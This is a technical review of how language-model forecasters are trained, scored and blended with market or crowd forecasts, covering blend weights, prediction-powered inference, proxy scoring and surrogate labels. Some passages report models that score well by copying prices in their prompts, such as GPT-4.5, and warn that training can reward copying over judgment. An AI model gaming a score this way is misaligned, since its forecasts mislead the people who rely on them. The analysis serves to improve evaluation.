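The price helped every forecaster in the table, but only the one that could search for news did better than the price. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price largely makes up for the lack of search, because it closes 42% of the gap between the AIA Forecaster's scores with and without search. But search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so the news seems to have added mostly information that the price did not contain.

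The AIA Forecaster's lead is less certain than it looks, for three reasons. It is based on 76 questions, and Alur and colleagues did not report a direct significance test against the price. ForecastBench also scores unresolved questions against the latest crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that only 57 market questions from that round had resolved by August 2026, so some of the 76 scores probably did not depend on outcomes.

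The price that ForecastBench shows to forecasters is also ten days old when their forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions from all rounds, Dominus found a Brier score of 0.084 for that older price and 0.077 for the price on the due date. A system that searches the news up to the due date can gain from those ten days without being any better than the market at judging evidence. (The opposite problem, a crowd forecast recorded too late, can reveal the outcome.)

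Murphy's main system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a similar result on 200 newer ForecastBench market questions. The model received the market price, searched for news and kept a running summary of the evidence with a probability. It scored better than the price (0.026 against 0.034), but the difference was not statistically significant. The same model with the price and search but without the summary scored 0.045, worse than the price. Two other systems that received the price, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B, each answered half of these questions and scored slightly worse than the price, though not significantly.

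### How access to prices hides weak forecasting

A model with poor judgment can score well by staying close to the market price it is given. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30% and the market price is 34%. Without seeing the price, one model would answer 60% and another 35%, so their expected Brier scores would differ by 0.0875. If both see the price and move only a tenth of the way from it toward their own forecasts, they answer 36.6% and 34.1%, and the difference shrinks to 0.0027. Telling them apart would then take a very large number of questions, even though the first model would be nearly useless without a market.

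In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models, but its forecasts stayed close to the market prices in its prompts. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a correlation of 0.994 between the two. GPT-4.5 gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. ForecastBench now has a separate leaderboard for models that do not receive prices.

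Dominus measured how much the market price helps by comparing ForecastBench test runs in which the same models answered the same questions with and without it. Adjusted for question difficulty, the typical Brier score was about 0.235 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price it was about 0.102, worse than the roughly 0.085 that copying the price would have scored. Nearly all of the models' accuracy with the price came from the market, so the 0.102 alone could make them look like better forecasters than they were.

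Models that are given the market price usually end up less accurate than the price because they change it for bad reasons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave models news and current prices for events on Kalshi. Among markets that resolved Yes, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, even when the market was almost certain. This comparison leaves out markets that resolved No, where lower probabilities would have been more accurate. Over all 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, given the same prices, did worse, scoring 0.219. In a smaller test on 100 events, models that saw only prices did almost as well on average as models that saw prices and news.

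A fair report on a model given the market price includes that price's score and, ideally, the model's score on the same questions without the price.

### Forecasting takeovers with and without the price

The takeover study by Jajal and colleagues used outcomes to train XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs were the market's estimate and 26 facts about each deal, such as its value and who owned the company's shares. The study's fine-tuned language model did not receive the market's estimate.

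| Forecaster | Balanced Brier score | Correlation with the market |
|---|---|---|
| Market's estimate, recalibrated | 0.199 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost with the market's estimate | 0.186 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.151 | 0.36 |

XGBoost did somewhat better than the recalibrated market, which suggests that facts about a deal can improve on forecasts based on its price alone. The language model did even better and agreed with the market much less, so it had probably found information in the documents that investors had not fully used. Jajal and colleagues did not give the language model the price directly or combine its forecasts with the market's, so they did not measure how much its forecasts would help an investor who already knows the price.

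The balanced score also makes the market look less accurate than it is. Only about one deal in seven ends badly for shareholders, but the score gives good and bad endings equal total weight. The best answer for a deal with a 10% chance of failure is then about 40%, so the score penalizes an accurate market price. The recalibrated market is therefore a fairer comparison than the original estimate, which scored 0.229.

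Jajal and colleagues also report that XGBoost did badly on questions where the market's forecast was far from the outcome. On a version of the Brier score that emphasizes those questions, XGBoost scored 0.280 and the language model scored 0.187. But those questions can be identified only after they resolve, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than both XGBoost and the recalibrated market (0.301).

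### Copying, and questions without a crowd

A model trained with the crowd forecast in its input may learn to copy it. Copying earns most of the available reward from the start, while the extra reward for reading the evidence well is small and depends heavily on luck. The risk is greater if the training target mixes the crowd forecast with the outcome, because the model can then get closer to the target by repeating a number in its prompt. For each question, a trainer should therefore either hide the crowd forecast from the model or use the outcome alone as the target.

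Copying the crowd forecast can help only when there is one. As Lee and colleagues note, market predictions exist only for events that have a market, and people may want an AI forecaster most for questions that no crowd has answered. For those questions, the formula needs another starting point, such as how often similar events happen.

Changing the starting point is not enough when there is no crowd forecast. The model also has to learn to correct for all the evidence, rather than only for what the crowd missed or underweighted. Suppose a widely read report should raise the probability of an event from a base rate of 20% to 53%, a change of 1.5 in log-odds. On questions with a market, traders have already accounted for such reports, so training teaches the model to make no correction. If the model does the same on a question without a market, it will answer 20% instead of 53%.

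A trainer could teach the model both to correct the crowd and to forecast without it by hiding the crowd forecast on a random share of training questions and telling the model that none is available. On those questions, the model can earn a good score only by using the evidence. The trainer would also have to block forecasting sites and articles that quote the odds, as Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets in their tests without prices. Hiding the forecast on 30% of 10,000 questions would leave 7,000 for learning where the crowd errs and 3,000 for learning to forecast alone. Using every question both with and without the forecast would avoid this split, but repeating the outcomes would make them easier for the model to memorize.

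No published experiment appears to have tested how well a model trained with crowd forecasts as an input performs without them. The ForecastBench runs with and without market prices differed only in the prompt, so they do not show what a model would learn from such training. Even a successful test with prices hidden would leave some doubt, because the questions would still be ones selected for a market. Questions that no crowd has answered may be vaguer, further in the future or harder to research, so a trainer would also need to test the model on resolved examples of those.

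## When does a blend of model and crowd beat both?

A trainer can also withhold the crowd forecast from the model and average the two forecasts afterward. The model can then answer questions that have no crowd forecast, and the trainer has to estimate only one number from resolved questions, the model's weight in the average.

### The best weight

Suppose the available evidence supports a probability of p, and the crowd and the model each miss p by an error that averages zero over many questions. The crowd's error has a standard deviation of σc, the model's has a standard deviation of σm, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ. If the model's weight is w, the blend is

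(1 − w) × crowd forecast + w × model forecast,

and its expected squared error is

(1 − w)²σc² + w²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσcσm.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the model:

w = (σc² − ρσcσm) / (σc² + σm² − 2ρσcσm).

The formula comes from a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger on combining forecasts. The model's weight is positive whenever ρ is below σc/σm, so blending in a model less accurate than the crowd can still improve on the crowd's forecast if their errors differ enough.

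For example, suppose the crowd is typically off by 10 percentage points and the model by 15.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Best weight on the model | Squared error of the blend | Reduction compared with the crowd alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.0069 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.0087 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.0096 | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0% |

Above 0.67, the formula gives the model a negative weight, which moves the crowd forecast away from the model's. Trainers usually restrict the weight to between 0 and 1 instead.

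These reductions apply only to the crowd's avoidable error. With a correlation of 0.3, the blend lowers the Brier score by 0.0013, so if the crowd scored 0.150, the blend would score about 0.149.

A blend beats the crowd alone at any weight on the model between zero and twice the best weight, and half the best weight still gives three-quarters of the gain. But an equal average would give the model a weight of 0.5, more than twice the best weight of 0.23, and the average's squared error of 0.0104 is slightly worse than the crowd's.

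Nobody can measure σc, σm or ρ directly, because nobody observes p. Brier scores are enough, however, because the randomness of the outcomes cancels out of the formula. If Bm and Bc are the Brier scores of the model and the crowd, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts, the best weight is

w = 1/2 − (Bm − Bc) / (2D).

A less accurate model therefore deserves some weight if its Brier score trails the crowd's by less than D. This version also works when the forecasts are biased. A trainer can calculate D as soon as both forecasts exist, but can't calculate the Brier scores until the outcomes are known.

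### Blends that beat the crowd

Halawi and colleagues averaged their 2024 system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times as much weight, a ratio they had chosen on older questions. On the test questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, the crowd 0.149, and the blend 0.146. The blend's improvement over the crowd is about as large as the standard error of the crowd's score, but the comparison is more precise than that suggests because all three forecasts covered the same questions. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, a simple average scored 0.233, better than the system's 0.238 and the crowd's 0.240.

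Alur and colleagues found a larger gain with their AIA Forecaster in 2025. They collected 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that had been open for at least a week and traded at least 5,000 contracts. They asked the forecaster about each market at five dates and fitted the blending weight that gave the best Brier score.

| | Liquid markets | ForecastBench markets |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 | 0.075 |
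| Market price | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Blend | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Weight on the AIA Forecaster (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) |

On the liquid markets, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the price, but a blend that gave it a third of the weight beat both. Alur and colleagues scored each question with a weight fitted on the others, so a question's own answer did not affect its weight. However, all 322 markets resolved within seven weeks, and the same weight may not suit another period. The comparison also used raw prices, so some of the gain could have come from recalibration. The AIA Forecaster's forecasts were extremized, and averaging them with prices would move overly cautious prices closer to 0 or 1.

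On the easier ForecastBench markets, the blend beat the market but not the AIA Forecaster alone. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.075, the same as when it received the market price, so its forecasts probably already reflected most of what the price could add.

### Blends that fell short

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, found no gain from blending. Starting in September 2026, they saved web search results every two days for 150 open Polymarket and Kalshi questions. After the questions closed, they showed four language models only these saved results, leaving out anything that mentioned the market price. By the time of the analysis, 144 of the questions had settled.

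| Forecast | Brier score at the last collection | Brier score over all collections |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| 20% models, 80% market | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Market alone | 0.176 | 0.199 |

Giving the market more weight brought the blend's score closer to the market's, but the blend never beat the market. The scores in the last two rows are too close to show that a 20% weight on the models did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

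The average of the four models was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its discrimination. The models almost matched the market on ordinary sports contracts but fell behind on questions such as album sales, review scores and awards. For one album, the searches returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. Traders gave a 99% chance that it would sell more than 50,000, and it sold 61,000.

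Tao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with access to the outcomes, to explain the cases where the models trailed the market most. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. Gemini was also one of the four forecasters, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

A trading simulation also suggests that the models' disagreements with the market contained little information. Tao and colleagues bought the side a model favored whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than 5 cents, then sold at the next collection. All four models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar. Trading costs explain part of the loss, but prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts.

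The best model was much more accurate than the people in a tournament on new ventures, reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The tournament used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs ranked the projects by the amount they predicted each would raise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the final amounts, compared with 0.45 for the best investor and 0.19 for the managers' pooled ranking.

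Combining the best investor with the best model gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model's own. Equal weighting was part of the problem, but better weights would hardly have helped. If the combination was roughly an equal average of standardized scores, the three correlations imply that the best weight for the investor was less than a tenth. The investor and the model had read the same standardized descriptions, so the investor had little information to add. Combining the two best models raised the correlation to 0.77, but with only 30 projects this gain was not statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues picked the best human and the best models after seeing the results, which makes them all look somewhat better than they are.

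### When models add the most

A fixed weight is the same for a market that opened yesterday and one that closes tomorrow. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested whether that makes sense by asking ten language models about 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search the web but did not receive the market price. The table shows how much lower (+) or higher (−) three models' Brier scores were than the market's at the same moment.

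| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +17% | +9% | −13% |
| A quarter of the way through | +6% | −10% | −40% |
| Halfway | −14% | −34% | −96% |
| Just before closing | −83% | −96% | −133% |
| Price between 40% and 60% | +30% | +22% | −12% |
| Price below 10% or above 90% | −69% | −107% | −150% |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none came close just before it closed. Seven beat prices near 50%, but all ten did much worse than prices near 0% or 100%. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it won 81% of the time on markets priced near 50% and 20% of the time on those priced near 0% or 100%.

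Lee, Mostafa and Shastri suggest that few traders set the early prices, which leaves public information for a model to find, and that traders later act on news faster than a model can find it. Other results fit the claim about later prices. Halawi and colleagues' system came closer to the crowd at earlier forecast dates, and the models in *FORECASTGYM* trailed the market by 0.043 at the last collection but by 0.025 over all collections.

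The evidence that models beat early prices is weaker, because the models could have seen later information. All the markets resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but some had opened months earlier, so the training data could include news from after the first forecast date. The models also searched the web after the fact, with a filter meant to exclude later pages. When Tao and colleagues tested such filters on 60 questions, the search results practically revealed the answers to 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. Leaked information helps most when the market is still uncertain, so it could produce the same pattern as real skill. A general leaning toward No may also have mattered more than missing information on some questions, since 73% of the markets resolved No.

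### Weights that depend on the question

The *TimeSeek* results suggest varying the model's weight in the blend with the circumstances. For example, a trainer might give the model a weight of 30% when a market is new and priced near 50%, and no weight when it is about to close and priced at 97%. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri propose learning such weights but did not test them.

The danger is that each additional weight has to come from fewer outcomes. If v is the average of p(1 − p), the variance that chance adds to each outcome, then a weight fitted on n independent questions has a standard error of about

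√(v / (nD)).

In the example with errors of 10 and 15 points and a correlation of 0.3, D is 0.0235. If v is 0.15, a weight fitted on 100 questions has a standard error of 0.25, which is larger than the correct weight of 0.23. The fitted weight will therefore often be negative or more than twice the correct value.

On average, error in the estimated weight adds v/n to the blend's Brier score. With 100 questions, it adds 0.0015, more than the 0.0013 improvement from a perfect weight. The trainer needs about 120 questions for the gain from a single weight to offset this error. Separate weights for five stages of a market's life and four price ranges would need about 2,300 questions, unless blending helps much more in some of the 20 groups than in others. Restricting weights to between 0 and 1 limits the added error but does not eliminate it.

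On ForecastBench, the blend scored 0.079, worse than the AIA Forecaster's 0.075, because Alur and colleagues had to estimate the weight for each question from the other 75. The best weight for all 76 questions could not have scored worse than the AIA Forecaster alone, because the options included a weight of 1 on the AIA Forecaster.

Patterns in small groups of questions can also disappear on new questions. On Halawi and colleagues' validation questions, their system beat the crowd when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, scoring 0.199 compared with 0.246. On the later test questions, its advantage in the same range shrank from 0.047 to 0.002. A trainer relying on the validation result would have given the system far too much weight.

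One remedy is to fit a single overall weight, then move each group's weight only part of the way from it toward the value fitted to that group alone, as with recalibration slopes. Another is to make the weight a simple function of one or two quantities, such as the distance of the price from 50%. This uses all the questions to estimate two or three numbers instead of 20.

### Why different errors matter

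When forecasters are combined, disagreement has a precise value. For a blend of two forecasts,

Brier score of the blend = (1 − w)Bc + wBm − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two Brier scores, and the last is the benefit of disagreement between the forecasters. If they always agree, blending their forecasts doesn't improve the score, however accurate they are.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to groups of language models. They built teams of five forecasts from a pool of five models, with up to three forecasts from the same model, and scored all 101 possible teams on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament to find the best one.

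The best combination used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained on forecasting questions, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own but was the hardest to replace. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored 1.7 points lower. Leaving out Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so the measured gains are probably too high.

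A model whose errors differ from the crowd's improves a blend only if it is also reasonably accurate. In *TimeSeek*, the sizes of Intellect-3's errors had the lowest correlation with the market's (0.19), but it was one of the least accurate models. Combining models with each other cannot add information that all of them lack, and even the best pair, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, had a Brier score 4% worse than the market's. Douven found a much larger gap on Manifold questions, where the average of a group of language models had twice the Brier score of market prices from the same date.

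*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) summarizes research by Jeddi and colleagues which found that models' forecasts become more like the crowd's as the models improve. This similarity reduces the benefit of blending only if it comes from shared mistakes, since forecasts also become more alike when both get closer to the true probability.

Shared mistakes matter even more when nobody knows how good the model is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a person who knows their own accuracy but is unsure of the AI's. If the person knew the AI's accuracy, almost any new information from it would help. Without that knowledge, the person is still guaranteed to gain if the AI is at least slightly informative and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires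 a better AI or a less accurate person. On several benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that human and language model errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

Byun and Wilder therefore recommend training models to provide information that people lack. Training on crowd labels alone does the opposite, because a model that copies the crowd adds nothing to a blend. A trainer who plans to blend should compare versions of a model by the blend's score on resolved questions rather than by the model's score alone.

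The trainer could train the model directly on the blend's score, but the model's answers would then no longer be estimates of the true probability. Suppose the crowd says 40%, the true probability is 46% and the model's weight is 20%. The model's best answer is then 70%, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%. That answer would be 24 percentage points too high if someone used it without the crowd forecast.

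In work on geopolitical questions that predates large language models, adding machine forecasts modestly improved the human ones, even though the machines were very weak on their own. The best method treated the machine as one exceptionally skilled member of the crowd, so its weight shrank as more people answered. If the machine counts as 20 people, for example, its weight is 29% alongside 50 people and 4% alongside 500. Reducing its weight this way makes sense when people's errors are random, because those average out in a larger crowd, but it gives the machine too little weight when most of the crowd makes the same error.

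People can also revise their own forecasts after consulting an AI. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when its instructions made it overconfident. Byun and Wilder cite a 2024 review of decision-making more generally, in which most studies did not find that people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone.

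### What separates the successes from the failures

The published scores are enough to calculate D for several tests, and D gives the weight that would have been best. The figures below are approximate because the scores are rounded.

| Test | Model's Brier score minus the crowd's | Average squared disagreement (D) | Best weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, full system | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.23 |
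| Halawi and colleagues, GPT-4 without news | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.06 |
| Alur and colleagues, liquid markets | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| Tao and colleagues, all collections | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.02 |
| Tao and colleagues, last collection | 0.043 | 0.034 | Below 0 |

Model strength explains the difference between the first two rows. Without news, the best weight for GPT-4 was only 0.06, so at the usual weight of 0.20 the blend scored 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.149. The model does not have to be the best available, though. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 with access to news produced a blend as good as the full system's.

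A model's strength relative to the crowd doesn't fully explain whether blending helps, because the models in *FORECASTGYM* trailed the market by less over all collections than Halawi and colleagues' system trailed its crowd. The results differed because of how much the models' information overlapped with the traders'. If traders know everything a model knows and more, and both use their information perfectly, the gap in Brier scores equals D and the model's best weight is zero. Over all collections, the models came close to this case, with a gap of 0.025 and a D of 0.026. By the last collection, the gap was larger than D, so the models were also making mistakes that traders avoided.

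The questions may have contributed to this. All the questions in *FORECASTGYM* were due to close within two weeks, and most were about sports or culture. Alur and colleagues left out sports and used many forecast dates further from resolution, when traders may have missed more. Tao and colleagues also tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but it still trailed the market by 0.018 over all collections. None of the models could search for the missing information, because they had only the saved search results.

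Market liquidity, or how much people trade, affects how well the crowd forecasts. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) studied 16 Polymarket markets on US flu hospitalizations, which typically had only $15,000 to $25,000 in weekly trading. In the first market, traders put 7.8% of the probability on totals lower than the number already reported. Dudley and Magdaleno blended the market prices with FluSight, a combination of epidemiological models, and got the best Brier score by giving the market no weight. But a blend can also help when trading is substantial, as it was in the markets where Alur and colleagues found their gain.

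A blend's score is convincing only if its weight came from questions other than the ones being scored. Halawi and colleagues took their weight from earlier questions, and Alur and colleagues left out each question in turn when setting theirs. Dudley and Magdaleno fitted and scored their weight on the same 16 markets, which can only make a blend look better. The market received no weight even with this advantage to the blend, which is informative, but 16 markets from one flu season are too few to show that it should never receive any.

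## How can resolved questions correct crowd labels on unresolved ones?

Recalibration and blending both need outcomes, which are scarce when questions take a long time to resolve. A trainer may have crowd forecasts on thousands of open questions but only a few hundred resolved ones. Using only the resolved questions would leave most of the data unused, but a model trained only on the open ones would learn the crowd's errors. The trainer can use the resolved questions to measure how far off the crowd's labels are on average, then correct the labels on the open questions.

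### The corrected loss

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for problems where true labels are scarce and predictions are plentiful. They had machine-learning predictions in mind, but crowd forecasts can take their place. The trainer minimizes

average loss against the crowd label on open questions
+ average of (loss against the outcome − loss against the crowd label) on resolved questions.

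If the resolved questions are a random sample of all the questions, the average loss against crowd labels is the same on open and resolved questions, apart from chance differences. The training loss adds one of these averages and subtracts the other, so they cancel however biased the crowd is. That leaves the average loss against outcomes, which the trainer would have minimized if every question had resolved.

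The simplest case is a model that gives every question the same probability. Suppose the crowd forecasts on the open questions average 0.40. On 400 resolved questions they averaged 0.42, but only 36% of those questions resolved Yes. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast is

0.40 − (0.42 − 0.36) = 0.34.

The crowd was 6 points too high on the resolved questions, so the method subtracts 6 points from the crowd's average on the open ones. The result is below 36% because the crowd gives the open questions slightly lower probabilities than the resolved ones.

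This estimate is more precise when the crowd's error varies less between questions. If the crowd's Brier score on the resolved questions is 0.16, the variance of its error is 0.16 − 0.06², or about 0.156. With very many open questions, the standard error is √(0.156/400), or about 0.020. Outcomes alone would give an estimate of 0.36, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64/400), or 0.024.

The crowd labels are therefore worth about 190 extra outcomes. The gain is modest because crowd forecasts with this score explain only about a third of the variation in outcomes. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted how many true labels a researcher would need to reach a statistically significant result, and found both larger and smaller savings.

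| Task | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 |
| Income and private health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |

In the crowd example, about 270 outcomes would give the same precision as 400 without crowd labels.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried treating the predictions as true, and in every application the resulting confidence interval missed the correct answer. Adding more predictions makes the problem harder to notice. If 10,000 crowd forecasts average 40% with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval runs only from about 39.5% to 40.5%, although the best estimate is 34%.

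A very poor crowd can make the corrected estimate noisier than outcomes alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by multiplying the crowd's contribution by a weight w. For an average, the estimate becomes

share of Yes outcomes + w × (average crowd forecast on open questions − average on resolved questions).

A weight of 1 gives the original 0.34, and a weight of 0 ignores the crowd and gives 0.36. When there are many open questions, the best weight w is the slope of a line fitted to outcomes against crowd forecasts, which is zero if the forecasts contain no information. Unlike the weight in a mixed target, w affects only the noise and does not add the crowd's bias to the result, because the two crowd averages differ only by chance.

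### Training a forecaster on corrected labels

Squared error also shows what the correction does to a model that gives different answers to different questions. If the model's forecast is m, the crowd's c and the outcome o, then

(m − o)² − (m − c)² = 2m(c − o) + a term without m.

Each resolved question pushes the model's forecast down if the crowd was too high and up if it was too low, and the push is equally strong whatever the model currently answers. A model that can recognize individual questions will therefore end up forecasting 0% or 100% on every resolved question and matching the crowd on every unresolved one, having memorized the outcomes without learning anything about the crowd's bias.

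Angelopoulos and colleagues proved their guarantees for quantities such as averages and regression coefficients, which cannot memorize questions in this way. Someone training a language model can get closer to those conditions by first fitting a small correction to the crowd forecasts on resolved questions, such as a shift in log-odds for each broad subject. They can then apply the correction to the crowd forecasts on open questions and train the model on the corrected labels. None of the training experiments described earlier used either version.

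The crowd forecasts on the two sets of questions must also be made the same length of time before resolution. If the open questions have a year left, the trainer should calculate the correction from forecasts made a year before the other questions resolved. Last-day forecasts would make the crowd look too accurate and the correction too small. If a model's forecasts replace the crowd's as labels, that model must not have trained on the resolved questions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only when the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them.

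### Scoring forecasters before questions resolve

A trainer may also want to compare two models while the questions are still open. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) scores forecasts against a proxy for the outcome, such as a crowd forecast. If the proxy is too high by b on average, the forecast with the best expected score is also too high by b, just as a model trained on crowd forecasts learns the crowd's bias. The paper proves that the quadratic proxy score is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast gets the best expected score, exactly when the proxy is unbiased at every true probability. The outcome itself is also an unbiased proxy, but it has the largest possible variance.

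They tested the idea on forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. Their proxy was the average forecast with its log-odds doubled, which turns 60% into 69%. They used up to 30 questions to pick the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs, then checked each choice against outcomes on 30 other questions.

Proxy scores identified the better forecaster slightly more often than outcome scores when based on four or fewer questions, but less often when based on more. After adjusting for chance in the test itself, Witkowski and colleagues estimated that with 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time and outcome scores 82%. They suggest that the proxy did worse with more questions because it was somewhat biased.

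Proxy scores were more useful for predicting which forecaster would do better on the same questions. Scoring two forecasters against the proxy on 30 open questions correctly predicted which would do better on those questions 71% of the time, the same rate as scoring them on 30 other questions that had resolved. A trainer could use proxy scores to choose between versions of a model without waiting for the questions to resolve.

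However, a model scored against the crowd loses points for disagreeing with it even when the model is right, as in Levy's test against market prices. Subtracting a bias measured on resolved questions would remove this penalty on average if the open questions have the same bias.

*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) compares proxy scores with surrogate scoring rules, which use the forecasts to guess a yes-or-no answer and then correct for how often such guesses are wrong. If the guess is wrong 20% of the time, whether the true answer is Yes or No, the correction amounts to counting a guess of Yes as 1.33 and a guess of No as −0.33. When the true answer is Yes, these values average 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, the value of a correct label. The method estimates the error rates from forecasts on many questions, but a trainer with some resolved questions could measure them directly.

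### Predicting slow outcomes from early signs

Economists and medical researchers face a similar delay when they want to know whether a training program raises earnings or a drug prolongs life. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a prediction of the final one. They call this prediction the surrogate index, and it requires three assumptions:

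- Unconfoundedness: after adjusting for known differences, the people who received the treatment are comparable to those who did not.
- Surrogacy: once the early results and background facts are known, the treatment tells nothing more about the final result.
- Comparability: the early results predict the final result equally well in the old data and the new.

The same approach can supply labels for a forecaster. Suppose the question is whether a government elected in 2026 will still be in power in 2036. The trainer can use data on past governments to estimate the probability that a government lasts ten years, given its approval rating and budget deficit after one year. At the end of 2027, the trainer can look up the new government's figures and use the corresponding probability as a label for forecasts dated 2026.

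This setting has no treatment, so the unconfoundedness assumption isn't needed. The surrogacy assumption now requires the label to reflect everything in the model's evidence that still matters to the outcome. If the evidence mentions a constitutional reform that will help governments stay in power, but the label uses only approval and the deficit, training will teach the model to ignore the reform. Comparability requires approval and deficits to predict whether governments survive as well in the coming decade as they did in the past.

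Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training program in California. They used data from three locations to learn how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters predicted later results, then estimated the program's effect in a fourth, Riverside. The estimate was close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller.

Companies have tested the idea over shorter periods. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data to predict the 63-day effects of changes at Netflix. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time, but identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear long-term benefit. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates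 of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone, without using it to predict the final result, gave no detectable improvement over existing practice.

Early signs can mislead when something new produces them. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company learns from informative advertisements that people who click often buy. If it applies this to clickbait, it will predict sales that never happen. Also measuring the time people spend on the website would reduce the error. Similarly, a trainer should prefer several different early signs to one.

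### Later crowd forecasts as labels

The simplest early sign of an outcome is an earlier measurement of the same quantity, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls an autosurrogate. For a forecasting question, the nearest equivalent is the crowd's forecast at a later date. Lee and colleagues propose using it as a label for unresolved questions.

Their SpaceX example shows when this helps. Suppose again, for illustration, that the February test has a 50% chance of success, and that the launch has a 50% chance of success after a good test and a 10% chance after a bad one. The correct December forecast for the launch is then 30%. A crowd that gives the test a 75% chance of success will forecast 40% in December. Once the test result is known, the crowd will forecast either 50% or 10%, with equal probability, and these average to the correct 30%.

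If the crowd wrongly believes that a good test means a 70% chance of success, its later forecasts will be 70% or 10%. These average 40%, so the error remains. The table shows the expected squared error when a model learns from the average label on 21 such questions.

| Label | Crowd wrong about the test | Crowd wrong about what follows a good test |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd forecast before the test | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
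| Crowd forecast after the test | 0.0019 | 0.0143 |
| Outcome | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

A later crowd forecast removes errors about events that have happened since the earlier one, and it is less noisy than an outcome. But it keeps the crowd's errors about events that haven't happened yet, and it adds some noise.

The rule about forecast dates limits only what the model may read, so a later forecast can still be used as a training target. Outcomes are used the same way, and they arrive even later. If the later forecast is the correct probability given what people know by then, its average over all the ways events could unfold is the correct probability at the earlier date. Both the later forecast and the outcome must stay out of the model's prompt and search results.

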